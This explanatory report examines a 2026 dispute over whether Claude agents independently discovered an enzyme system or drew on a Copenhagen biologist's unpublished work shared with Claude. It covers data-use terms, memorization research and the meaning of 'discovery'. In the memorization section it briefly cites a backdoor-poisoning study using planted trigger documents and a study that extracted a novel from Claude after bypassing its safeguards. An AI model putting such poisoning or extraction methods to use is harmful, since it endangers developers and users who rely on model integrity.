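Mestre first objected publicly through Carl Zimmer of The New York Times, four days after the announcement. He then spoke to the Spanish news site elDiario.es and CNN. Over those eleven days, he became more specific about what he had known and more cautious about how it might have reached Anthropic. Anthropic gave its main answer at the start and did not reply to CNN.

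### The New York Times, 27 September

Mestre's team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Zimmer's article. Anadolu Ajansı adds that the team had done so for three years, which would mean since about autumn 2023. By then, Mestre says, he had known about the jumbo-phage enzymes for about a year. He told the Times that the team had given Anthropic important findings about the enzyme over the three years.

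A draft manuscript would do this most directly, because it states the results. Code usually reveals less, but a script for analysing phage genomes may still name the genomes, the genes and the features its author is looking for. Some scientists take precautions against this. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproduction at the University of Münster, now uses AI only to check code for errors, and first replaces the variable names and parameters with generic labels, according to a 19 October article by 张.

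Mestre told the Times he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". He may have meant versions released after his team shared the material, which could include Mythos 5, the model that ran the search. Or he may have meant versions that Anthropic has yet to release. The past tense fits the first meaning better, but Anadolu Ajansı took him to be worried about models still to come.

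Mestre presented his team's influence on Claude as a possibility. In Anadolu Ajansı's paraphrase, he said the real issue was whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or whether his team's work had partly steered it, and he thought it was important to raise the question.

His two complaints do not depend on each other. His team could have seen ART first even if none of its data reached the search. If the data did reach the search, Anthropic could not say that its agents had found the system independently, even though nobody had published it.

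### Anthropic's statement

Anthropic had replied by 28 September, when Anadolu Ajansı carried its statement in Turkish. Bot Mutiny quotes part of the English text. Anthropic made three points:

1. It is "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system".
2. Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", that is, on user conversations.
3. Its molecular biology team has no access to those conversations.

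Mestre does not dispute the first point, since he agrees that his team had published nothing. Anthropic neither accepted nor disputed that the team had known about the enzymes and their repeats for some time. The company would have had to see his unpublished work to judge that.

According to 张's summary, Anthropic did not know of any research describing the same biological finding. That would be a much stronger denial, since it would also cover unpublished research. The English quotation and the Turkish translation both include the word "published", so the denial was probably limited to published research.

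The second point directly addresses Mestre's suspicion. Anthropic did not name Mythos 5 in the passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, but its denial is about Claude in general, so it should cover that model. The word "any" should also cover Mestre's conversations, whatever kind of account he had. If the statement is true, Claude did not learn about the jumbotrons by training on those conversations. The statement is only about the past, so it gives no assurance about the next model.

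With its third point, Anthropic ruled out a different route, in which one of its biologists read Mestre's conversations and used them to plan the search. In the remarks the Times quoted, Mestre had talked about training, not about people reading his conversations. MIT Technology Review described his worry more loosely on 28 September. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of that article, he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Anthropic's answer covers only its molecular biologists, who would have had the most use for the material, and not its other employees.

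All three points are general. None of them reports that anyone at Anthropic had looked into Mestre's case in particular.

OpenAI had gone further in a similar dispute a few weeks earlier. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had spent a year working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Buckmaster announced their progress on 7 September, and OpenAI announced the next day that its agents had solved the problem, 张 reports. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on what the two had typed into its tools. OpenAI replied that it had investigated and that the pair's recent use of Codex, its coding tool, could not have influenced the model or the result, according to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary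 of a Science article.

If Anthropic is right that no user conversations go into training, it would not need an investigation, even though one would sound more thorough. But Mestre has to trust a general assurance, just as Buckmaster has to trust OpenAI's account of its own investigation.

### Mestre stops using Claude, 28 to 30 September

Anthropic's denial did not satisfy Mestre. By 28 September he had said he was stopping all use of Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*. On 30 September elDiario.es published Martínez Ron's interview with him. Its headline quotes Mestre as saying that he will leave Claude and that he recommends looking for alternatives.

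So he was giving up one company's product, not AI in general. This fits Research POP's later remark that the scientists in these disputes have become more interested in how companies handle their data, rather than simply stopping their use of AI.

Leaving Claude keeps Mestre's future work away from Anthropic but does not affect three years of earlier conversations. Research POP warns that deleting a conversation may not immediately erase every copy the provider holds. Mestre also has a reason to keep his conversations. If he discussed the repeats with Claude in 2025, a dated conversation would be evidence that he knew about them then, although it would also confirm that Anthropic's servers had held the information.

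The elDiario.es headline was stronger than anything Mestre had told the Times. It describes a Spanish biologist who "también" ("also") suspects that AI has stolen his ideas; the "also" presumably refers to Buckmaster. The introduction says the scientific community is shocked and reports calls for action.

### The CNN interview, 8 October

CNN published Hunt's *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why* (2026) on 8 October. In it, Mestre was more precise about what he had shared. According to Recul's summary of the interview, Mestre's private Claude account held analyses of these viral systems as well as the dissertation drafts, and he had used Claude extensively while completing his doctorate. He had spoken to the Times of unpublished information that the team shared. The two descriptions are compatible, since a doctoral dissertation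 normally includes work done with colleagues.

"Private" probably means that the account was Mestre's own, not the university's. An institution's contract may bar the provider from training on its users' data, as Research POP explains, but someone with a personal account has to check the settings, including any exceptions for feedback and safety reviews. Recul does not report which settings Mestre had chosen or when he gave Claude the material about the repeats.

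His claim of "essentially the same finding" also went further than anything he had told the Times about the overlap. He rejected the idea that two groups had merely been studying similar proteins.

His accusation, by contrast, became weaker. He told CNN that he was not claiming Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and that he could not show that it had. He found it more plausible that the search had relied on considerably more prior scientific knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

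This objection differs from the one he made eleven days earlier, when he asked whether Claude had learned from his data. He had not withdrawn that question, since "prior scientific knowledge" could include his drafts, but the phrase could equally mean published papers or the experience of Anthropic's own biologists. The new objection could therefore be correct even if everything in Anthropic's statement is true.

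Anthropic did not respond to CNN's emailed request for comment, Recul reports. Amodei had already written that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude", according to Bot Mutiny.

The table sets Mestre's position after the CNN interview beside what Anthropic has said on each point.

| Point | Mestre's position | Anthropic's public answer |
|---|---|---|
| His team knew about the enzymes from 2022 and the repeats by September 2025 | Claims it | No direct answer; knows of no earlier publication |
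| His unpublished work and ART are the same finding | Claims it | No direct answer |
| Anthropic trained Claude on material his team had shared | Suspects it, without proof | Denies training on any user conversations |
| The search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous" implies | Finds it more plausible | No reply to CNN; the announcement describes a limited human role |
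| Anthropic deliberately took his work | Does not claim it | Says its molecular biologists cannot see user conversations |

Anthropic's firmest denials concern one point that Mestre admits he has no proof of and another that he does not claim. The two sides have hardly engaged with each other on what Mestre's team knew.

### Later reports and statements

Some later coverage went further than Mestre had. On 16 October the Turkish newspaper Sabah published *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), with a headline about a "stolen scientific discovery" and an introduction that described a major copyright and ethics crisis. Mestre had told CNN on 8 October that he was not alleging deliberate taking. Recul and 张 report that his complaint concerns credit and the use of his data, and neither mentions a copyright claim.

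Zhang's article of 19 October is closer to what Mestre had said. It reports that he sees a clear overlap between ART and his team's research, especially in the repeats beside the RT and the related molecules, but that he cannot tell whether his work influenced Anthropic's finding and has no evidence that the company directly used his unpublished results. This admission is broader than his earlier one to CNN, which was about deliberate taking, because it also covers influence that nobody at Anthropic intended or noticed.

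张 also reports Anthropic as saying that Claude's distinctive contribution was to recognise the RT as part of a larger system. The company had said much the same in its announcement. This is a fair reply to the objection that the enzyme was already known, but it does not address Mestre's claim that his team also knew about the repeats, because an RT with a repeat array beside it is already a larger system.

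Another possible defence is that agents can keep making discoveries from accumulated human knowledge without seeing a scientist's private data, as argued by Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley. Irving expects researchers to find repeatedly that an AI has reached an answer before them. According to 张, OpenAI declined to comment on this prediction and Anthropic did not respond.

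Tom Howarth covered both disputes in Science on 20 October. According to Research POP's summary of the article, he repeated Anthropic's denial, and neither Mestre nor Buckmaster claimed to have proof that a company had used his work.

Anthropic continued to publish on ART in the meantime. Recul reports that a preprint appeared on 11 October on bioRxiv, where biologists share papers before peer review.

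Mestre has spoken publicly for his team, telling the Times that "we" had known about the repeats for more than a year, so his co-workers' accounts would be useful. Bot Mutiny, Anadolu Ajansı, 张 and Research POP report no statement from any of them or from the University of Copenhagen.

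## Could Mestre's unpublished data have reached Claude's search?

According to Sabah, Mestre told Anadolu Agency in October that ART and his jumbotrons consist of the same genes in the same viruses. Even if he is right, the match is weak evidence of a leak, because phage genomes are public and two competent searches of them ought to find the same genes.

Better evidence would be a detail shared by Mestre's drafts and the agents' reports that others would not necessarily arrive at from the same genomes. It might be a nickname, an odd choice of where the system begins and ends, or a wrongly labelled gene. Finding one would require comparing his drafts with Anthropic's session logs.

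Mestre's findings could have reached the search in three ways. Anthropic could have trained the model on his conversations, an employee could have read them, or the model or staff could have picked up the findings from a public text such as a talk abstract or a thesis. If none of these happened, an agent found the array in public DNA sequences without his findings.

### What Mestre gave Claude access to

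Mestre kept drafts and analyses on a private Claude account. He told Anadolu Agency that extensions also gave Claude access to parts of his research environment, including Slack messages and the Google Drive that held the team's projects, Sabah reported. Claude could therefore have seen more than he typed, including his colleagues' work.

An extension of this kind fetches a file while Claude works for the user who connected it. It does not give other copies of Claude access, so the agents in Anthropic's search could not have opened his Drive through it. A file's contents could have influenced them only by first entering the training data of Mythos 5.

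Neither Recul nor Sabah reports which plan Mestre had, how he had set the training option, whether he ever sent feedback on an answer, or when he discussed the repeats with Claude, all of which matter under Anthropic's terms.

### Anthropic's data terms

In June 2024 Anthropic said that it had so far not trained its generative models on any data submitted by customers or users, and that it would do so only with a user's explicit permission (quoted in Willison, 2024).

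On 28 August 2025, Anthropic began requiring users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until 8 October to answer. The setting was on by default, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning it off agreed. According to Sabah, Mestre now wants companies to obtain explicit consent instead of relying on unclear defaults.

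The choice covered new conversations and old ones that the user reopened. These were the main rules under the 2025 terms:

| Type of conversation | Could Anthropic train on it? | How long did Anthropic keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer plan, training switched on | Yes | Up to five years |
| Consumer plan, training switched off | No, apart from feedback and flagged conversations | Until the user deleted it, then up to 30 days |
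| Sent to Anthropic as feedback | Yes | Five years |
| Flagged for breaking the usage rules | Yes, mainly for safety work | Up to two years |
| Business, education or API account | Not unless the customer agreed | Depended on the contract |

Users who later turned off the training setting kept their conversations out of future training runs, but Anthropic could not remove those conversations from models it had already trained. According to its help pages, Anthropic also excluded the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive from training, unless someone copied them into the conversation. This would have protected most of Mestre's Drive, but not a draft he pasted into a chat.

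The main change in 2026 concerned businesses. Anthropic announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (1 September 2026) that it would store business customers' data in cloud systems the customers control, in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use its Fable 5 and 5.1 models without Anthropic retaining their data. Neither measure would help someone with a personal account.

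For those users, Anthropic's *model training notice* still lists three kinds of conversation as training material: those a user submitted as feedback, those Anthropic flagged for violating its rules, and those a user chose to share. Turning the switch off does not exclude the first two from training.

The terms permit some training on user conversations, while the company denied in its September statement that any had taken place. Both can be true, since a company may have permission to use data without using it, or may collect conversations for a long time before training a model on them. But it would be a little strange to ask every consumer for permission in 2025 and then use none of the resulting data in a leading model of 2026.

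Anthropic may also have used "user transcripts" in a narrower sense that excludes, for example, conversations sent as feedback or new training exercises written from patterns in user conversations. There is no evidence that it did, and the natural reading is a flat denial. Such a denial deserves some weight because many employees know what went into the model, and any of them could expose a false one. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by stating whether Mythos 5 learned from opted-in conversations, feedback, flagged conversations or anything derived from them.

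### Training on his conversations

If the denial is wrong or narrower than it sounds, this route still requires several things to have gone a particular way:

1. Mestre had a consumer plan with the training switch on, or the relevant conversations reached Anthropic as feedback or through a flag.
2. He discussed the repeats, or reopened an old conversation about them, after the new terms applied to him and before Anthropic fixed the training data for Mythos 5.
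3. The material survived filtering.
4. The model learned enough from it to change what an agent did months later.

The second condition is easier to meet than it looks. Mestre says his team knew about the repeats by September 2025, when Anthropic was introducing the new terms. He also used Claude heavily while finishing his doctorate, when his drafts would have been most complete.

The length of the window depends on when Anthropic trained the model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes Fable 5 as the first public release built on Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on the market by 1 September 2026, so Anthropic trained Mythos 5 before then, but this doesn't establish the cut-off date for its data. The window could have lasted a few months or most of a year.

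If the data leaked by this route, Mythos 5 should be able to reproduce, without internet access, some information about jumbo-phage RTs that nobody had published, and an otherwise similar model should not.

### How much a model keeps of a rare document

Models retain very little of most individual texts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that a model can hold about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The estimate comes from training hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Once the training text exceeds a model's capacity, the model increasingly learns general patterns instead of particular passages.

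A language model is much more likely to memorize a passage that is repeated in its training text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues tested this in *Hubble* (2025) by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into training text a controlled number of times. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the total amount of training text, so a password that appeared once was easier to recover from a model trained on 100 billion tokens than from one trained on 500 billion. Models could also forget a passage if training continued long enough without it.

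Suppose a dissertation draft has 80,000 tokens and a leading model is trained on 20 trillion. Both figures are assumptions, but they are roughly right for a long thesis and a large model. The draft would make up four billionths of the training text. If only relative frequency mattered, it would take 40 copies of the draft to match the weight of one copy in Wei and colleagues' larger collection.

Someone who repeatedly pasted revised chapters into a chat could have produced forty copies. Anthropic removes some repeated text before training, according to its training notice, though near-copies are harder to catch. It could also have used conversations late in training, when the dataset is much smaller and the model has less time to forget. The calculation suggests that Mythos 5 is unlikely to be able to recite Mestre's thesis, but the model could still have learned something from it.

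The famous cases of recitation involve texts that are copied and quoted all over the internet, whereas Mestre's drafts were on one person's account. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), for example, Ahmed and colleagues recovered almost 96% of a well-known novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards.

Using a fact is also harder for a model than reciting a passage. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (presented in 2025), Yang, Band and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 265 books and articles, then asked it questions about them without the texts. Training on the original 1.3 million tokens did not help. Training on 455 million tokens of varied rewrites, produced by another model, raised accuracy from about 39% to 56%. A model is unlikely to learn to use a finding that appears in a few similar drafts, although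 three years of varied discussion would improve the chances.

Even without giving the agent a usable fact, a leak might have made an RT beside repeats seem more interesting. Sun and colleagues studied a similar effect in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025). They trained models on 1,320 short texts containing surprising statements and found that key words from those texts turned up in unrelated answers. As few as three exposures were enough. The effect was stronger for words to which the model had assigned a low probability before training, which might include a phrase like "repeat array" in a discussion of jumbo-phage RTs.

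Their models were given the new texts during additional training, which favours the newest material. In ordinary training from scratch, Souly and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, needed about 250 planted documents to make a model produce gibberish whenever a rare trigger phrase appeared in its input. That number barely changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This fits poorly with the idea that only relative frequency matters, perhaps because the trigger was so unusual that nothing else in the training text conflicted with it.

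These experiments suggest that training on Mestre's conversations, if it happened, could have made Claude slightly more likely to investigate ART. None of them shows that one user's drafts can change what a model of this size investigates.

### Whether an outsider could tell

Researchers use this kind of test, called membership inference, to decide whether a text was in a model's training data. The usual clue is that the model assigns a slightly higher probability to a text it was trained on than to a similar text it was not trained on.

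Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest versions of this test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many comparison models, some with a given text and some without, and used them to judge how a target model should respond if it had or hadn't trained on that text. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and the comparison models trained on over 20 billion tokens. Under realistic conditions, when given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test ranked them correctly less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

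Suppose such a test flags 60% of texts that were in the training data and 30% of those that were not. A positive result would then double the odds that Anthropic had trained on the text. If the odds were 1 to 20 before the test, they would be 1 to 10 after it, and Mestre would still be far from showing that Anthropic had trained on it.

In practice he could not run even this test, because he cannot train comparison models on Claude's data and Anthropic has not traditionally given customers the exact probabilities the method uses.

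Testing a large set of drafts together would be more informative than testing one, but it needs a fair comparison set. Mestre's later drafts would not be a fair comparison, because they differ in date and content. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in 2024 that such differences can seriously undermine these tests. On several standard test sets, they beat published detection methods with simple classifiers that did not use the model and instead told the two sets of texts apart by differences such as dates.

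One could also ask Claude about jumbotrons, but a negative answer would be weak evidence that it hadn't learned about them, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recall it on request. pharmaphorum reports that Fable 5's safeguards reroute questions in some areas, including biological research, to an earlier Opus model, so someone who questioned Fable 5 might be testing that model instead.

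Official disclosures do not help much either. California's AB 2013 requires developers to describe the sources or owners of their training data. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises Anthropic's disclosure for amounting to little more than the internet and data people sell it.

### Employees reading his conversations

Mestre's data could have reached the search without any model training. An employee with access could have read his conversations, realised that an RT beside repeats was worth pursuing, and told the people planning the search. If so, the prompt should have steered the agents towards jumbo phages or repeats, or the search plan should have been oddly efficient at reaching them.

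The published descriptions of the prompt suggest otherwise. They describe a broad request for new RT systems, and the agent found the array indirectly. Searching 1.9 billion protein clusters would also be a roundabout way to find something already known, unless the aim was to hide where the idea came from. Mestre does not accuse anyone of that.

Anadolu Ajansı reported that Anthropic says its molecular biology team has no access to user conversations. Other employees may have some access. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a 2026 pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 consumer-plan conversations from April and May. The researchers submitted questions and received results without seeing the raw conversations.

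Anthropic says in its account of the pilot that its Societal Impacts team helped the groups set up their questions in a tool called Anthropic Insights. They tried the tool on a public collection of chats before running it on Claude users' data. So Anthropic can analyse consumer conversations in bulk, and at least one team outside biology works with the results. This does not mean that anyone there can open a named user's chat, and nothing connects the pilot with ART.

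Anthropic's case is weakest at the stage after the search, when people read the agents' reports and decided to follow up ART. Someone who had heard of the jumbotrons might have been more likely to pick that report, and the session logs would not show it. But a biologist could more easily have heard about them from a colleague than by reading Mestre's chats. Seth Shipman's remark that many people knew about these systems makes it fairly plausible that a colleague was the source.

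### Public texts

Talk abstracts, posters, theses and shared code often describe findings long before they appear in a journal. According to Anthropic's training notice, its web crawler, ClaudeBot, collects public pages and does not open password-protected ones. If one of Mestre's colleagues had posted an abstract online that mentioned the repeats, Claude could have learned about them without anyone misusing a conversation.

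Anthropic also buys data and obtains some non-public collections from businesses. These sources are unlikely to include an unfinished dissertation, but nobody outside the company can check.

If the data reached Claude through public text, that text should exist, and someone could find it in a conference programme, a university repository or a web archive, with a date before the model's cut-off. Agents could also look things up, so one could have found the text during the search, in which case the session log would record the visit. Once the dispute began, Mestre had strong reasons to mention such a text, because it would have proved his priority. His silence is modest evidence against this route, at least for anything his own team wrote.

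Everyone could still have missed an obscure line in another group's supplementary data, or a less direct source, such as biology exercises that Anthropic's own scientists wrote for Claude. The notice lists data that Anthropic generates internally, and the company's announcement describes one team that both trains Claude in biology and does laboratory work. Exercises about finding odd DNA beside RTs would make Claude better at noticing ART, even if the scientists who wrote them had never heard of a jumbotron.

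Published papers might have been enough to direct Claude's search to an RT gene with a row of repeats beside it. A model exposed to work on DRT2, or to the account of DRT10 in *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase*, would already associate RTs with repeated DNA.

### No leak

To find ART independently, the agent needed to have the DNA in its database, open that stretch, recognise the array and see its importance. The DNA was in the database, and general knowledge would have been enough to recognise the array and see why it mattered. It is less certain that the agent opened that stretch, because the agents could have read only a small share of the raw DNA.

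Mestre's supporters unintentionally strengthen this explanation. Shipman says many specialists already knew about the systems. If so, several people had presumably noticed them without reading Mestre's drafts. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* reports that critics quoted by MIT Technology Review thought finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats was the easy part of the work. The easier the pattern is to find, the less need there is for a leak to explain how Claude found it, so calling the finding routine weakens the claim that it probably depended on secret information.

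If Claude found ART without Mestre's data, a capable model with no access to that data should sometimes report ART when given the same task. It might not do so every time, because small differences in the order of work could lead the agents to something other than ART.

### What the logs and internal signals can settle

The agent found the repeats by reading the DNA itself, according to the session logs that Yoon and colleagues describe. This is good evidence against one version of the leak, in which someone wrote "look for repeats beside jumbo-phage RTs" into the prompt or gave the agent Mestre's files, because either would appear in a complete log.

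Training leaves no such entry. If Mythos 5 had learned from Mestre's drafts that these enzymes were exciting, the agent would still have opened the DNA, seen the repeats and called them spectacular. A biologist may follow up an idea from a talk without remembering where it came from, and a model is even less able to report the source of its inclinations.

The signals that respond to repeated DNA also cannot explain why the agent thought the array was worth reporting. They probably came from training on many kinds of repeated text, and they would be present even without Mestre's conversations.

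A more useful experiment would test the agent on artificial arrays placed beside several kinds of RT, including some unlike anything Mestre studied, with the real ART mixed in. A model that detects anomalies in general should report most of them. Repeatedly reporting jumbo-phage arrays while ignoring equally striking ones would be harder to explain without some earlier exposure.

### A worked example

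Bayes' rule can combine these considerations. It multiplies the odds of a leak, estimated without considering the discovery, by how many times more likely the discovery was with a leak than without one.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the odds of a leak were 1 to 20 to begin with, or just under 5%, having already allowed for Anthropic's denial. Suppose also that the search had a 0.9 chance of reporting ART if Mestre's data had reached it, and a 0.5 chance if not:

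- The discovery is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely with a leak.
- The new odds are 1.8 to 20, or 0.09 to 1.
- The probability of a leak is 0.09 ÷ 1.09, or about 8%.

The discovery has raised the probability, but not by much, because the search had a good chance of reporting ART anyway. Changing only that chance gives very different answers:

| Chance of reporting ART without a leak | Discovery is this many times as likely with a leak | Probability of a leak afterwards |
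|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 90 | 82% |

The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who trusted Anthropic's denial more and started at 1 to 200 would reach less than 1% in the original example, and only 31% even if the search had a 0.01 chance of finding ART by itself.

The 0.9 probably overstates how much a leak would have helped. If a few drafts in a huge training collection had raised the chance of the discovery only from 0.5 to 0.55, the discovery would be very weak evidence of a leak, and the probability of a leak would stay at about 5%.

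These percentages are illustrative, not estimates of what happened. The example shows which missing number matters most, and researchers could measure that number, unlike the company's intentions or Mestre's memory.

### Feasible tests

Researchers could test this directly by repeating the search. They would give the original prompt and database to a model whose training data cannot include Mestre's conversations, block its access to anything published since 23 September 2026, and count how often it reports ART. Twenty runs with no successes would suggest that the chance of such a model reporting ART is below about 14%, while ten successes would suggest that the 0.5 in the example is about right.

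A Claude model from before the chats is the obvious choice, but it might fail simply because it is weaker. A recent model from another company would be a useful second test if Mestre's team had not shared the same work with that company and the model's training ended before the announcement. Each full run would process about 200 million tokens, a substantial cost for a university but a modest one for an AI developer.

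Other tests are cheaper:

- **Searching the training data.** Anthropic could look for the group's terms in everything Mythos 5 learned from. "Jumbotron" alone would return a great many stadium screens, so the search should combine it with "reverse transcriptase" or use the catalogue numbers of the phage genomes in Mestre's drafts. An independent examiner could compare coded fingerprints of long passages, so that neither side had to show the other its text. A match would prove that the material was there, not that it influenced the agent. Finding none would be strong evidence against a leak through training, though a search for exact passages could miss rewritten material.
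- **Asking Anthropic what it holds.** Mestre works in Denmark, so he can use European data protection law to request the personal data the company has about him. Anthropic's notice promises a reply within one month, or up to three for complicated requests, but it allows for lawful refusals. His own account settings and the dates of his conversations might rule out the training route within an afternoon.
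- **Publishing the prompt and the session logs.** Outsiders could check whether anyone mentioned repeats or jumbo phages before the agent did, and whether it consulted an overlooked public text. All 949 logs would be better than the one that found ART, because they would show how the agents treated other unusual DNA.
- **Checking dated drafts.** Mestre could give a trusted third party his files, with their version histories from Google Drive. These could establish when his team knew about the repeats and the partner gene, and whether the agent's report shares any of the drafts' peculiarities. If the drafts mention the repeats only after Anthropic had fixed the training data for Mythos 5, training on them cannot explain the discovery.

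## Late September and October 2026: was it a discovery, and was it autonomous?

Biologists began criticising Anthropic's announcement before Mestre went public. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of the gene-editing company Mammoth Biosciences, objected on X on 23 September. The times encoded in the post IDs show that he posted about three hours after Amodei announced a "Claude-led discovery" there. Harrington thought Anthropic was making too much of the finding, so his argument does not depend on what Mestre's team knew or what happened to its data.

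In his view, spotting an unusual group of genes and repeats tends to be the easy step, and a real discovery means working out what the system does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* reports that the post went viral and that the chair and chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly later endorsed it. Harrington has experience with the harder step. As a doctoral student in Jennifer Doudna's laboratory, he helped show what Cas14 does. Cas14 is a family of very small CRISPR enzymes found in DNA from microbes that nobody had grown.

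### Discovery

James O'Donnell took up the post in MIT Technology Review on 28 September. His article also ran in Japan, in MITテクノロジーレビュー, as *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*. He asks readers to imagine leafing through a library of millions of DNA sequences. A first step towards a breakthrough might be to find a strange sequence that encodes an interesting enzyme. Someone then has to work out what the enzyme does, and then how to make it do something useful. O'Donnell points out that Anthropic's agents found a repeating pattern around an enzyme biologists already knew, rather than a new sequence.

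Earlier genome mining supports Harrington's view of where the hard work lies. In their 2020 screen, Gao and colleagues had more than 150 candidate genes for every system they tested. Live Science's *188 new types of CRISPR revealed by algorithm* describes how, in 2023, a team that included Feng Zhang found the systems with a fast sorting algorithm and then experimented with four of them. Two were variants of a known type and made small, precise cuts in the DNA of human cells. One belonged to another known type, and the last was a new type that targets RNA. The experiments were needed to show that any of the 188 could cut human DNA.

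But biologists often call something a discovery before they understand it. The team behind the 188 reported all of them as new after testing four. People say that Ishino's group discovered the CRISPR repeats in 1987 and that retrons were discovered in the 1980s, although nobody knew the function of either until decades later. If nobody had published the combination of parts in ART before, it is a discovery in this ordinary sense, and applying a stricter rule to AI would be a double standard.

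Harrington suggested that AI companies should set a high bar now for what counts as a discovery, so that everyone appreciates the moment when an AI finds a fundamentally new biological mechanism. His worry about inflated language is fair, and a company can address it by stating plainly which kind of discovery it has made. Anthropic did this only in part. It said in its announcement that ART's function is unknown, but it also compared ART with CRISPR from the headline on.

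The table separates the senses in which people have used the word.

| Sense of "discovery" | Does ART meet it? |
|---|---|
| Describing a pattern that no earlier publication describes | Yes, as far as Anthropic knows |
| Being the first to notice the pattern | Mestre disputes this |
| Showing that the array is active | Yes, it produces distinct short RNAs |
| Showing that the RT, the partner and the array work together | Not directly; it is an inference from where the parts lie |
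| Explaining what the system does for the phage | No |
| Turning the system into a tool | No |

Aaron Engelhart, an associate professor at the University of Minnesota, was referring to the last few rows when he called the results preliminary. He told CNN that they "don't demonstrate gene editing or provide a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening", Recul reports. According to 张, the people who did the work also think it is too early to conclude that ART can edit genes, though they think it deserves study as a possible case of RNA guiding an enzyme. Engelhart's remark is more of a problem for Amodei, who had raised the prospect of gene editing on the first day.

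The fourth row deserves more attention than it received. Anthropic calls ART an enzyme system, which implies that its parts work together. Most of the evidence for this is that the parts lie side by side in the genome, which is a good clue in genome mining but can mislead when the genomes are closely related. Two phages with a recent common ancestor will share most of their gene order whether or not the genes are functionally related. The inference is strong only if the three parts have stayed together in phages whose genomes have otherwise diverged. A direct test would be to remove the partner gene or the array and see whether the RT still behaves the same way.

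### How much the narrowing is worth

O'Donnell credits the agents with legitimate scientific work for whittling 200,000 candidates down to a few worth exploring, and finds it notable that a general-purpose chatbot did it. He complains that once the debate is about whether Claude itself made a discovery, the only possible answers are breakthrough or bust. Useful screening then looks like a failure because it fell short of a breakthrough.

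The agents ran on a general-purpose model, the same kind that writes business software, and nobody had built it to classify RTs. But Anthropic also trains Claude in biology, and the agents worked in a purpose-built harness, so an ordinary customer who asked a chatbot for new enzymes might not get the same results. Still, the search shows that a team no longer needs a separate program for every oddity it hopes to find.

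How much that matters depends on what limits genome mining. Yoon and colleagues see the bottleneck as expert reading, whereas Harrington's argument implies that it is the later laboratory work. Both could be right, because a laboratory with more candidates than it can test gains a lot from a better shortlist.

A laboratory that tested 48 systems a year, the number in the 2020 screen, would need about 74 years to test the 3,564 families of possible partner genes that the agents scored, and about five months to test the 19 systems they wrote up. The agents' selection saves time only if those 19 are better candidates than a simple program would have picked, and Anthropic has published laboratory results for one of them.

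Researchers could also have found ART by more than one ordinary method. Some already program their genome searches to start from repeats, on the theory that reprogrammable systems evolve more easily from repeated units. A search of that kind in jumbo phages could have turned up the array and then the RT beside it. The agents' achievement was to notice the array during a survey for something else.

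O'Donnell also objects more broadly to how AI companies describe their systems. He says they could present them as tools that scientists use, like microscopes or supercomputers, but instead insist that the systems make discoveries themselves. Some scientists consider this incompatible with how knowledge usually advances, through collaboration and a growing stock of tools. He sees a similar problem in mathematics. After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Scientific American article accepted the solution but questioned whether it was the result mathematicians cared about most.

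News reports differed on whether Anthropic credited the discovery to its lab or to its AI. Hunt (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a reprint of the CNN report, that Anthropic said its lab "had used AI agents to discover" an unusual pattern. The Irish Times wrote that the company claimed its AI had "independently made a research breakthrough". Anthropic continued to make Claude the subject of its headlines, as in *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins*, published on 20 October.

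The comparison with a microscope understates what the agent did. The agent picked which stretch of DNA to open and decided that the repeats were worth pursuing, choices that a microscope's user would have to make. It worked more like a junior researcher given a topic and a dataset by a supervisor. Most biologists would say that such a researcher had found something, and would also want to know how much the supervisor had helped.

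### Autonomy

For some observers, the question of autonomy mattered more than the biology. In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, written for Smithsonian magazine, Bassi (2026) said that the system's usefulness, if any, remains unclear, but called the work a major advance because the AI made the discovery "mostly on its own". Most of the public interest in ART depends on the claim of autonomy, since few newspapers would have covered a human team's report of an RT of unknown function beside some repeats.

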